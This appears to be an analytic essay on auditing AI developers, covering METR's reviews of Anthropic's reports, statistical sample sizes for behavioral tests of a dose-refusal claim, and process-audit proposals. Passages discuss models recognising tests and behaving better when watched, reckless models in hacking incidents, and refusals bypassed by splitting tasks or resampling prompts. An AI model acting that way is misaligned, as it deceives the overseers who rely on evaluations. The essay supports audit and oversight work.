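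Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. If so, METR varied the analysis of Anthropic's tests without repeating them.

Readers can't check much of this work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and where they mattered. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

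METR also reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's August report, and it had access to the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

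In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. Commenting on later evidence, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

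These reviews are a good argument for letting auditors see the records behind a developer's claims. METR found a doubtful assurance, a miscounted answer and a summary that left out important uncertainty. All three were problems with how Anthropic reported what it knew. Reviewers are less likely to find a failure that neither they nor the developer has tested for.

### Shared blind spots

An auditor can find some of the failures that the developer's tests miss by running new tests, but only if the new tests don't miss them for the same reasons. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 models exceed their error limit and the developer's tests miss 30% of these. Then 60 bad models pass along with the 800 good ones, so about 7% of the models that pass are bad.

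The auditor then tests the models that passed, using a suite that would also miss 30% of all bad models. If the two suites miss models for unrelated reasons, the auditor's suite passes 18 of the 60 bad models that the developer's suite missed, and 2.2% of the models that pass both are bad. But if the auditor's suite resembles the developer's and misses 90% of those 60, it passes 54, and 6.3% of the models that pass both are bad. The auditor does the same amount of work in the second case but barely reduces the risk.

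The auditor can't see this overlap in the scores, because both suites report a pass either way. The auditor has to look for its causes, such as both suites using the same public benchmark. Two suites with entirely different requests can also share a blind spot if the same AI model grades the answers to both and makes the same mistakes each time. If both suites contain only single questions, neither will detect an assistant that gives in when the user asks again.

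The model itself can cause the overlap. If it recognizes a test, as METR feared Opus 4 might, it could behave well for both the developer and the auditor. Before the hacking incidents, an outside auditor who copied Anthropic's alignment tests would have missed the models' recklessness, as Anthropic did.

An auditor's tests can also be too different from the developer's. METR dropped its plan to test Anthropic's monitoring software because its examples poorly matched the behavior Anthropic wanted to detect. The auditor should keep the developer's claim and criterion but change the requests, graders and conditions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measurements instead of only validating those the company has selected.

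Repeating the developer's tests exactly is still worthwhile because it can expose false or mistaken reporting. For example, the scores may not match if the developer tested a different version of the model. But matching scores don't show that the tests covered the right behavior.

### Checking the dose tests

Suppose the developer in the medication-dose case ran 1,000 dose requests before release and recorded four failures, a rate of 0.4%. The auditor first needs to know who wrote the requests, who those people report to, and whether the developer left out earlier runs with worse scores. The auditor can then check the tests in four ways.

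| Step | What the auditor does | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Grade again | Has a pharmacist read the stored answers without seeing the original grades | Doses that the developer's grader missed |
| Send again | Sends the same requests to the assistant on sale | A different model, system prompt or filter from the one the developer tested |
| Vary | Rewords the requests, translates them, or asks again after a refusal | Good behavior that depends on the original wording |
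| Add | Sends new requests that resemble a sample from real users | Kinds of request that the suite left out |

For the first step, the sample of 60 in the PCAOB's example is too small. Suppose the developer's grader missed eight failures, perhaps because the assistant wrote "two of the small white ones" instead of a number of milligrams. The real failure rate in the suite would then be 12 in 1,000, above the limit. If the pharmacist reads a random 60 of the 996 answers graded as passes, there is about a 61% chance that the sample will include none of the eight. A sample of 60 is useful for detecting a 5% deviation rate in a control, but here errors in fewer than 1% of the grades change the conclusion. At 30 seconds per answer, the pharmacist could read all 1,000 in a little over eight hours.

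Individual answers may differ when the auditor resends the requests, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The auditor should therefore compare failure rates and investigate any gap larger than chance would explain. A large gap between the failure rates on the original and reworded requests would suggest that the developer had trained the model, perhaps unintentionally, to pass the original tests.

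Requests unlike those in the suite matter most for the claim. Suppose that 70% of users' dose requests are plain questions like those in the suite, and the assistant fails on 0.2% of them. The other 30% involve nicknames, other languages or a second plea after a refusal, and it fails on 5% of those. The overall failure rate is 0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 1.6%, so the claim is false. An auditor who sends 2,000 more plain questions can expect about four failures and will probably conclude that the assistant is safe. An auditor who sends 300 requests in the same proportions as users can expect about five failures, compared with three at a rate of exactly 1%.

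If the developer's results pass these checks, the auditor has good reason to use them, because the stored answers are real observations of the assistant's behavior and the pharmacist has confirmed the grades. The auditor could accept the results as evidence about plain questions and focus new tests on the other 30% of requests. This depends on reliable information about what users ask, so the auditor would also have to check how the developer sampled its usage logs.

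If the results fail, the auditor should do the testing directly. Annex VII of the EU's AI Act similarly requires an outside body that is not satisfied with a provider's tests to carry out adequate tests itself. The developer could also fix its test suite and rerun it, but the auditor would then need new requests that the developer had not seen, because the developer might have trained the assistant on the requests that exposed the problem.

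## How much behavioral testing process evidence could save

An auditor who accepts some of a developer's evidence still has to decide how many new requests to send. For the dose claim, which allows fewer than 1 failure in 100 ordinary requests, the auditor can calculate how far good process evidence could reduce that number. In this example, the auditor will accept a 5% risk of approving an assistant for which the claim is false.

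### The number of clean tests

Suppose the assistant fails on exactly 1% of requests, the lowest rate that would make the claim false. A randomly chosen request then has a 99% chance of getting a good answer, and n requests in a row have a 0.99^n chance of all getting good answers. The auditor needs enough requests to bring that chance down to 5%:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

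The auditor therefore sends 299 requests and approves the assistant if no answer is a failure. Assistants with higher failure rates are even less likely to pass. The calculation starts from the assumption that the claim is false. Cen and Alur compare such an assumption to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it.

Suppose the auditor tests the developer's controls and sets control risk at 50%. With inherent risk at 100% and no other tests, the audit risk formula then allows a 10% chance that the sample misses a bad assistant, and 230 clean answers are enough. At a control risk of 10%, the lowest in the PCAOB's table, the allowable chance is 50% and 69 clean answers are enough. Each halving of control risk reduces the required sample by about 69 requests, because 69 clean answers halve the chance that an assistant with a 1% failure rate goes undetected.

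A rule that allows no failures will often reject an honest developer's assistant. An assistant that fails on 0.5% of requests satisfies the claim but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 requests without a failure. The auditor could instead send 473 requests and allow one failure, which raises that chance to 32% and keeps the risk of approving an assistant with a 1% failure rate at 5%. But the auditor has to choose this rule before starting, because planning to send 299 requests and extending the test to 473 only after seeing one failure increases the risk to 7.6%.

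### Starting with some confidence in the model

An auditor can also use Bayes' rule, which combines the test results with how likely the model was to be good before the test. In the simplest version there are only two possibilities: a good model never fails, and a bad one fails on 1% of requests. If g is the probability that the model is good before testing, then after n clean tests:

Chance of a bad model = (1 − g) × 0.99^n / [g + (1 − g) × 0.99^n]

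This calculation has the same form as Leslie's formula for the risk that remains after a clean audit. An auditor who starts out 50% confident that a model is good needs 293 clean tests to bring the chance of a bad model down to 5%. If process evidence raises that starting confidence to 90%, the auditor needs only 75 clean tests. At 95%, the auditor needs none, because the chance of a bad model is already 5%.

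| Starting confidence in the model | Clean tests needed | Chance of a bad model if 50% was the right starting figure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 293 | 5% |
| 75% | 184 | 14% |
| 90% | 75 | 32% |
| 95% | 0 | 50% |

The last column shows the risk if the auditor's starting figure is wrong. If the auditor started at 90% when only 50% was justified, there is still about a 32% chance that the model is bad after 75 clean tests. The auditor would probably not notice the mistake, since even a bad model has a 47% chance of passing all 75. Process evidence can reduce the testing needed, but the saving depends entirely on the starting figure.

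A starting figure can go out of date, as the example of 200 careful and careless developers shows. There, 25% of all models were bad, but only 17.5% of those from developers with complete logs, so complete logs would reduce the number of tests needed from 184 to 139. Once every developer kept complete logs to qualify for fewer tests, the 17.5% would rise to 25%, and 139 clean tests would leave a 7.6% chance of a bad model instead of 5%.

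A developer might try to justify a high starting figure with its track record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. If the observer began with no idea how often the method succeeds, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, a developer would need eight good models in a row to justify a starting figure of 90%, and 18 for 95%. Someone would have had to test each of those models thoroughly to know that it was good. The rule also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are.

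The two-possibility calculation also underestimates the number of tests needed, because it assumes that a good model never fails. If good models fail on 0.5% of requests, a clean answer is much weaker evidence that a model is good. An auditor who starts at 50% would need 585 clean tests, and a good model would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all. In practice, the auditor would have to allow some failures and send even more requests.

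For the dose claim, process evidence would save little time. Cutting the test from 293 requests to 75 would save less than two hours for a pharmacist who takes 30 seconds per answer, and an auditor could easily spend longer than that reading the refusal examples. Process evidence could save much more where an expert needs hours to judge each result, or where the claimed failure rate is far below 1%.

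### Failure rates too low to test

The number of clean tests needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate. A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 requests takes 2,995 clean tests, and a claim of fewer than 1 in 100,000 takes nearly 300,000. The pharmacist would need about 2,500 hours to read 300,000 answers at 30 seconds each.

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem long ago, at far lower failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait, on average, more than a million years to see one failure with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

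Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered a shortcut in which engineers fix each fault they find, measure how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. But the remaining faults become rarer and so take longer to find. For one program, they estimated that finding the last fault needed to reach the target would take 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that receives inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes about 1.3 years. A chat assistant is somewhat like this, because an auditor can send thousands of requests at once. But they also point out that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it, as it does for the pharmacist.

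Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If an observer with no prior opinion watches a system run for some length of time without failing, the system has an even chance of failing within the next period of the same length. To expect a billion hours without failure, the observer would have to watch for a billion hours or start with a strong belief in the system. In one of their examples, to expect a million hours of operation after only 1,000 hours of testing, an observer essentially has to believe before testing that the system will run that long.

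Auditors need process evidence most when the claimed failure rate is extremely low, but that is also when they would have the most trouble justifying the starting figure. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining a good development record with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

### The worst case consistent with a belief

Conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method that researchers use for autonomous vehicles, shows how much an assessor can conclude from one or two stated beliefs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 in 2,000 demands.

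Before any tests, the worst case consistent with this belief is a 99% chance that the rate is exactly 0.0005 and a 1% chance that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then:

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495

This is about 1 in 95, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. However, a single success rules out a system that always fails. After 50 successes, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails on about 2% of demands. That rate is high enough to be harmful but low enough to give the system a 36% chance of surviving 50 tests. By Bayes' rule, the probability of this bad system falls from 1% to about 0.37%, so the chance of failure on the next demand becomes:

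0.9963 × 0.0005 + 0.0037 × 0.0202 = 0.000573

Fifty tests have reduced the worst case to about 1 in 1,750. More tests would help very little. The expert has expressed no belief in any rate below 1 in 2,000, so the worst case can never fall below that.

By the same reasoning, how much testing an auditor of the dose claim can save depends on how far below 1% the process evidence puts the failure rate. Suppose the auditor is 90% confident only that the rate is below 1%. In the worst case, a good assistant fails slightly less than 1% of the time and a bad one slightly more. Both are almost equally likely to give clean answers, so even many clean answers will barely reduce the 10% doubt. If the auditor is instead 90% confident that the rate is 0.5% or less, 149 clean tests reduce the chance of a bad assistant to 5%. Reaching 5% with only 75 tests requires 90% confidence that the assistant never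 fails. To save a lot of testing, a developer would need evidence that its assistant is much better than it claims.

Confidence that software is perfect can greatly lower the worst-case estimate of its chance of failure. Bishop and colleagues recalculate their example for an expert whose 99% confidence includes a 90% chance that the system has no faults. After 1,000 clean demands, the worst-case chance of failure on the next one is 0.000032, compared with 0.000504 without the belief in perfection. Rushby and colleagues apply the same reasoning to aircraft software. They add that certifiers initially need only enough evidence for perhaps the first six months with a small fleet, rather than for the aircraft type's whole lifetime. Safe flight during those months then supports the next six months with a larger fleet.

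The argument from perfection is also fragile. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that if an assessor has stated only a probability of perfection, a single failure makes the worst case as bad as possible. The failure shows that the software is imperfect, and the assessor has expressed no view on how often imperfect software fails. This is another reason the argument doesn't suit the dose claim, which allows some failures.

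Caution can also greatly increase the amount of testing needed. In one of Salako and Muhammad's comparisons, an assessor who initially considers every failure rate equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46. An assessor who keeps only part of that belief, by stating probabilities for three ranges of failure rates, needs between about 39,000 and 47,000. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the stated beliefs strongly influence the result, so assessors still need to justify them.

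Bishop and colleagues also describe a case in which regulators relied on process evidence before testing was complete. The software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was originally supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the plant's other safeguards, including a simpler backup system, found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. Regulators accepted this weaker figure based on the production process and extensive analysis of the code. After they licensed the reactor, extensive tests under realistic conditions supported the 1 in 1,000 figure.

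### What language models change

These calculations cover only sampling risk, the chance that a random sample is unrepresentative. The PCAOB distinguishes this from nonsampling risk, which comes from mistakes such as using an unsuitable test or failing to recognize an error. An auditor who makes such a mistake can examine every item and still reach the wrong conclusion.

With a language model, the easiest such mistake is to test it with requests unlike those of real users. Software engineers call the mix of inputs that a system receives in use its operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* that benchmarks can't measure reliability when their questions differ from this profile. The assistant in the earlier example fails on only 0.2% of plain dose questions but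 about 1.6% of dose requests overall. It has less than a 1% chance of passing a test of 299 requests that match real use, but a 55% chance of passing one of 299 plain questions and an 86% chance of passing one of 75 plain questions.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also limit their method to tasks that each start in a new chat. In a long conversation, one answer affects the next, so the results are not independent. They treat resistance to malicious users as a security question, separate from reliability, which concerns ordinary use.

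That separation matters because some users search for failures. If a request produces a dose one time in 50, an auditor who sends it once will probably see a refusal, but a user who sends it 50 times has a 64% chance of getting a dose. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested a small open model by sending it the same prompts many times. About 5.5% of its responses were failures when word choice was set to be as predictable as possible, and about 7.6% when it was set to be more random. Three or fewer attempts per prompt can hide such failures, according to the paper. Auditors should therefore repeat requests to find out what a persistent user could get, though spreading requests over many different questions is still the better way to estimate the average failure rate.

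Failures also cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models arithmetic problems built from templates, changing the names and numbers. In one template, problems containing the fraction 2/7 accounted for about 82% of one model's failures. If dose failures cluster by medicine, an auditor's requests may amount to far fewer independent tests. Suppose all medicines are equally common, and an assistant always fails on 1% of them and never on the rest. An auditor who sends 299 requests about only 30 medicines has effectively run 30 tests, and has a 74% chance of finding no failures. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) warn that assuming independence can make a reliability assessment "extremely optimistic".

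When failures cluster in certain kinds of input, testing can take fewer runs. Kim and colleagues used early results to learn which inputs tended to cause failures, then tested those inputs more often. To avoid skewing the estimate, they gave each result less weight the more they had oversampled that kind of input. Random testing would take about 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 precisely. In their best experiment, where the failure rate was somewhat higher, random testing needed 156 times as many runs as their method for the same precision. They achieved this saving using the models' answers, without any process evidence.

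The PCAOB lets financial auditors use smaller samples when they first sort items into similar groups. Process evidence might reduce behavioral testing in the same way, by showing the auditor where to look. If all of an assistant's failures occurred in one tenth of requests, an overall failure rate of 1% would mean a rate of 10% in that tenth, and 29 clean tests there would be about as informative as 299 clean tests on random requests. But the auditor would have to be right that the other nine tenths contained no failures. If they contained half the failures, an assistant with a 1% overall failure rate would have a 23% chance of passing all 29 tests.

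Changes to the model also make old results less useful. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault and leave a program less reliable than before. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 analysis by Littlewood and Wright, which found that counting the failure and assuming the repair changed nothing is more cautious than ignoring the earlier results and starting again. Under that assumption, one failure raises the total number of demands in the earlier example from 4,602 to 9,229. Even this may not be cautious enough for a retrained language model, since retraining can make the model worse.

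Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this could make the model look better than it is, or worse if it misbehaves because it knows that a simulation has no real consequences. Suppose an assistant fails on 2% of real requests but recognizes half of the auditor's requests as tests and always answers those well. It will fail on only 1% of the auditor's requests, and if it recognized all of them, it would fail on none, however many the auditor sent.

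How often this happens is uncertain. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and found that the ability to recognize tests depended more on training to follow instructions than on size, so small models may have it too. But models that recognize a test don't necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" of more than 1%, and another which found that models' behavior changed little when they mentioned being tested. The problem is probably smaller for dose questions than for elaborate simulations, because an auditor can copy the wording of real users' messages.

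### Audits that can stop at any time

The figure of 299 tests assumes the auditor fixes the number in advance and chooses requests at random. Auditors often prefer to read the answers as they arrive, follow up on anything odd and stop when they have seen enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests whose error rates hold however the auditor chooses the next request and whenever they stop.

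The method treats the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the model meets its target on every sizable group of requests. In the dose case, the target might be a failure rate of at most 1% in any group that makes up at least 5% of use. Suppose the auditor bets that a group's failure rate is 10%. Each failure multiplies the money by 10 (0.10 / 0.01), and each good answer multiplies it by about 0.91 (0.90 / 0.99). If the claim is true, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Reaching 20 at any point is therefore good evidence against the claim, and two failures among the first 18 answers would be enough to get there.

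Passing a model takes longer than rejecting one. The auditor first sets a budget of tests for finding a weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the budget runs out, no valid test can be more likely to pass a model that deserves it than to pass one wrongly. Once it runs out, the auditor bets in the model's favor. With a 1% limit, even if the auditor bets that the assistant never fails, each good answer multiplies the money by only 1 / 0.99, so it takes 299 good answers to reach 20. This method can reject a bad assistant after 18 requests, but passing a good one takes the whole budget plus at least as many good answers as the ordinary test.

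Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a system that extracted social information, such as whether a patient had stable housing, from 81 clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but this ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that didn't know the categories still learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In a separate experiment with simulated weaknesses in answering science questions, an auditor that already knew where the weaknesses were could reject a model after 15 to 25 observations. Auditors that followed fixed plans often passed the flawed models. A pass means only that the auditor's strategy found no weakness, so it is not very reassuring if the strategy was poor.

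Process evidence can give such an auditor a good first suspicion, for example that the assistant may fail to refuse in a language that the refusal examples left out. If the suspicion is right, the auditor can reject the assistant sooner, but if it is wrong, the auditor still needs 299 clean answers to pass the assistant.

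## Proposals that center audits on the developer's process

The dose claim is unusually easy to test because it concerns one kind of answer and sets a numerical limit. Most people who design AI audits ask broader questions, such as whether a company can be trusted to find its own models' faults, so they propose that auditors consult the company's records and staff as well as examine its models.

### Checking a company against its principles

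In *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (2021), Mökander and Floridi propose that auditors assess whether behavior is consistent with stated ethical principles. An auditor might examine the reasons behind a system's decisions, read its source code or study its effects on people. The auditor could work for a government, a contractor or the company itself, but must be independent of the company's daily management. Mökander and Floridi want these audits to run continuously and feed into the system's design, and they want the auditor to make sure that people have asked the right questions.

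An auditor in that role could confirm that the developer's staff had seriously discussed whether an assistant should ever give doses, but not learn how often it does. One of the 16 constraints Mökander and Floridi list on their approach is that tests may not indicate how a system will behave in the real world. This is a good reason to look beyond tests, but a record of a discussion is even weaker evidence of real-world behavior.

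Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed an audit for a company's own employees to carry out before launching a product (*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, 2020). The audit's five stages are scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents for the final report, and the findings can lead the company to abandon the product.

Raji and colleagues borrow several methods from other industries. One is failure modes and effects analysis, from aerospace, in which engineers list the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. Another is the design history file, from the medical device industry, which records a product's requirements, reviews, tests and changes.

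AI developers would struggle to copy another aerospace practice, traceability, in which engineers connect each requirement to the part of the design that meets it. Raji and colleagues point out that a model's weights are hard to interpret, let alone relate to requirements. An auditor could trace the dose policy to the refusal examples and the training run, but not to anything in the finished model that makes it refuse.

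Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models that outsiders usually can't, and they can act before a product harms anyone. But they work for the company that wants to sell the product. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) warn in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal auditing easily becomes "safety-washing", which makes a company look safer than it is.

### Governance, model and application audits

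Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, propose three layers of outside audits:

- A governance audit examines the developer. The auditor reviews its management and quality controls, creates a record of how it built the model, and establishes who is responsible for what.
- A model audit examines the model before anyone builds products with it. The auditor tests qualities such as performance, robustness, truthfulness and how easily someone could extract private training data.
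- An application audit examines a product built on the model. The auditor checks that its purpose is lawful and within the model's intended uses, then follows its effects after release.

Governance auditors need the most access, including to staff, internal documents and training data. Application auditors often need only the system's inputs and outputs. Auditors at each layer can also use findings from the others. If a model audit finds that the model is unreliable in Greek, for example, the application auditor can check whether a product for Greek users accounts for this. The governance auditor can then check whether the developer acts on problems reported from such products.

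This approach is only partly centered on process, since two of its three layers assess performance. Mökander and colleagues expect the third layer, governance audits, to directly affect malicious use, through rules about who may use a model, and leaks of private information, through the handling of data. They expect governance audits to have only an indirect effect on most other risks, including misinformation and users' excessive trust in a system. An assistant that gives people individual doses risks both misinformation and excessive trust, so on their account the dose claim is mainly a matter for model and application auditors.

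One of Mökander and colleagues' examples also shows how the layers depend on each other. A 2018 study found that commercial gender classifiers were less accurate on darker-skinned women, and the companies that made them quickly improved their products. Mökander and colleagues infer that the main cause of the disparity was poor risk management, which a governance audit might have found. But the companies made the improvements after outsiders had tested the classifiers and published the results.

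### Certified management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in 2023, lets a company choose which of the 38 listed controls it needs, as long as it explains why it left out the others. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller check each year. If major models come out about every 110 days, roughly ten will appear in that time, and the certificate does not cover how any of them behaves.

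The certificate summarizes the certifier's examination of the company's controls. An AI auditor would find it more useful to know which products the certifier covered, which controls the company left out and what faults the certifier found. If the certifier had carefully checked the change logs for refusal training, the auditor might not need to repeat all of that work. Those details could reduce the testing of controls, but they wouldn't show how often the assistant gives a dose.

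Gomez and colleagues note that AI companies already publish security certificates, including some under ISO standards. But they see little evidence that outside assurance yet covers the companies' overall governance or whether the companies follow their own safety frameworks.

### Regulation through management

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that governments should regulate AI the way some US states regulated toxic chemicals, by requiring companies to plan for their own risks instead of setting detailed rules for their products. Regulators or outside auditors would examine the plans and how the companies carried them out. According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), nearly all Western regulation of AI so far takes this form.

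Coglianese and Crum's examples include a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her or predict whether their paths would cross. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have called for more testing at night. If so, the process audit would have helped by leading to more behavioral testing.

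They doubt that regulators could write uniform tests for general-purpose models, but they accept performance tests for narrow tasks, such as braking a car. They also accept that a regulator might require a chatbot to respond in a set way to a well-defined danger, such as by offering a crisis hotline to someone who asks about self-harm. The dose policy is a rule of this kind, so an auditor can test it even though the assistant has many other uses.

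### The company as the unit of audit

Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed proposal. Their auditors would check a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Auditors would examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. They would check the hardware partly because unexplained use of it could reveal a model they did not know about.

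Brundage and colleagues want to audit the whole company in order to avoid what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor reaches a correct finding about one part and wrongly treats it as a finding about the whole. They describe four kinds:

- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier one, such as a version with weaker safeguards that the company made for a particular customer.
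- **Configuration drift.** The auditor examines a system whose settings differ from those in use, or the company later changes a filter, a tool or the system prompt.
- **Non-compositional safety and security.** The auditor examines the parts separately, but they behave differently together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might help with it when software breaks the task into many small steps. Conversely, strong safeguards can make a model with dangerous abilities fairly safe to use.
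- **Boundary mismatch.** The auditor finds the public product secure, but the company guards the model's weights poorly. A thief could run the stolen model without any of the product's filters.

In the first three cases, an auditor could often correct the error by testing more systems or using more realistic conditions. The auditor needs access to the company mainly to learn which systems and settings exist. Only boundary mismatch requires evidence about the company itself. The abstraction errors therefore support wider testing as well as examining the organization.

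Auditors who examine controls can make the same mistakes. For example, if they review a well-run release gate for the main assistant, they learn little about a customer's version that never went through it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

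| Level | Time | Main access | Main work | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Test for dangerous abilities; do limited red-teaming; interview key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
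| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions; staff in several departments | Rerun some of the company's tests; do extensive red-teaming; compare decisions with policy | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and processes, and all relevant staff | Monitor systems continuously; review major decisions as the company makes them | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
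| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and physical sites | Use several independent teams; inspect without notice; check the hardware for tampering | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are rough. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought the higher levels might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

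They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's October 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating is harder to classify. Its length and use of internal data resemble those of an AAL-2 audit, but repeating the developer's tests is an important part of AAL-2, and METR apparently didn't repeat any of Anthropic's.

In this scheme, auditors who learn more about a company also test its products more, though someone familiar with financial auditing might expect them to test less. At AAL-1, the auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value, which is one reason the assurance is limited. At AAL-2, they read decision records, interview more staff, do more red-teaming, and rerun some of the company's own tests. Company documents help them work more efficiently, but they base their conclusions mainly on evidence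 they gather themselves.

This doesn't count against relying on controls, because a company's statement is not a tested control. A developer's written statement that it trained its assistant on the approved refusal examples is only an answer to an inquiry, the weakest evidence in the PCAOB's ranking. The auditor can inspect the control by tracing those examples into the training run.

The scheme doesn't support controls reliance either. Financial auditors decide how much risk to accept, then choose a combination of evidence that keeps the risk to that level. Brundage and colleagues instead describe the evidence needed for different amounts of confidence. Two AAL-2 audits could in principle combine tests of controls and tests of behavior in different proportions, but the scheme has no rule for how much of one can replace the other.

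### Too many uses to test

One argument for auditing the developer's process is that nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model. Auditors can still examine how a company looks for problems, even if neither they nor the company can list them all in advance. Manheim and colleagues compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, where inspecting the finished product isn't enough to show that it is safe. Medicines are only a partial parallel, because drug regulators require clinical trials of a drug's effects as well as inspecting how it is made.

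Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made the best-known criticism of process audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). Mökander summarizes Power's view that financial auditing is a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to provide comfort. Power worried that auditors end up checking an organization's control systems instead of its actual work. Organizations also change to suit the audit. Verma and colleagues quote Power's earlier description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable".

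An AI developer could respond to an audit by holding more meetings and writing fuller minutes. The auditor would have more to review, but the assistant might give just as many doses as before. Power's criticism also exposes a weakness in the argument about uses. An auditor can review a plan that covers a thousand uses in a few days because the review doesn't require finding out what the model does in any of them.

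Mökander draws a more favorable lesson from Power, that regular and open procedures can build trust between parties with competing interests. But users benefit from that trust only if the company deserves it. Mökander also warns that safety audits can become box-ticking exercises, and that the false sense of security they create can make accidents more likely.

A better reply to Power is that behavioral tests can become rituals too. Manheim and colleagues point out that OpenAI had access to many of the questions and answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Such access, they note, can make a test misleading even if the company never trains on the questions. To make a process audit less of a ritual, Raji and colleagues suggest asking engineers to describe how they assess risks instead of answering yes or no. An auditor could go further and test the model on a few uses picked at random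 from the developer's plan.

### Models that change faster than reports

Gomez and colleagues point out that findings about governance stay accurate longer than findings about a model. Brundage and colleagues would therefore review slow-changing matters, such as safety culture and release rules, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an additional review, and software would continuously monitor the behavior of systems in use. An audit's conclusions would expire automatically if an important assumption behind them stopped being true.

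This is a sensible way to schedule the work, but governance findings stay valid for a long time partly because they contain so little information about any particular model. The safety committee could keep its power to block a release for three years while the assistant's failure rate rises from 0.5% to 3%.

A long-lasting finding also gives the company something to advertise. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for software that interprets DNA evidence, discusses "audit washing", in which an audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. Badly designed standards can contribute to this because an auditor may be able to comply with a standard without achieving its intended purpose.

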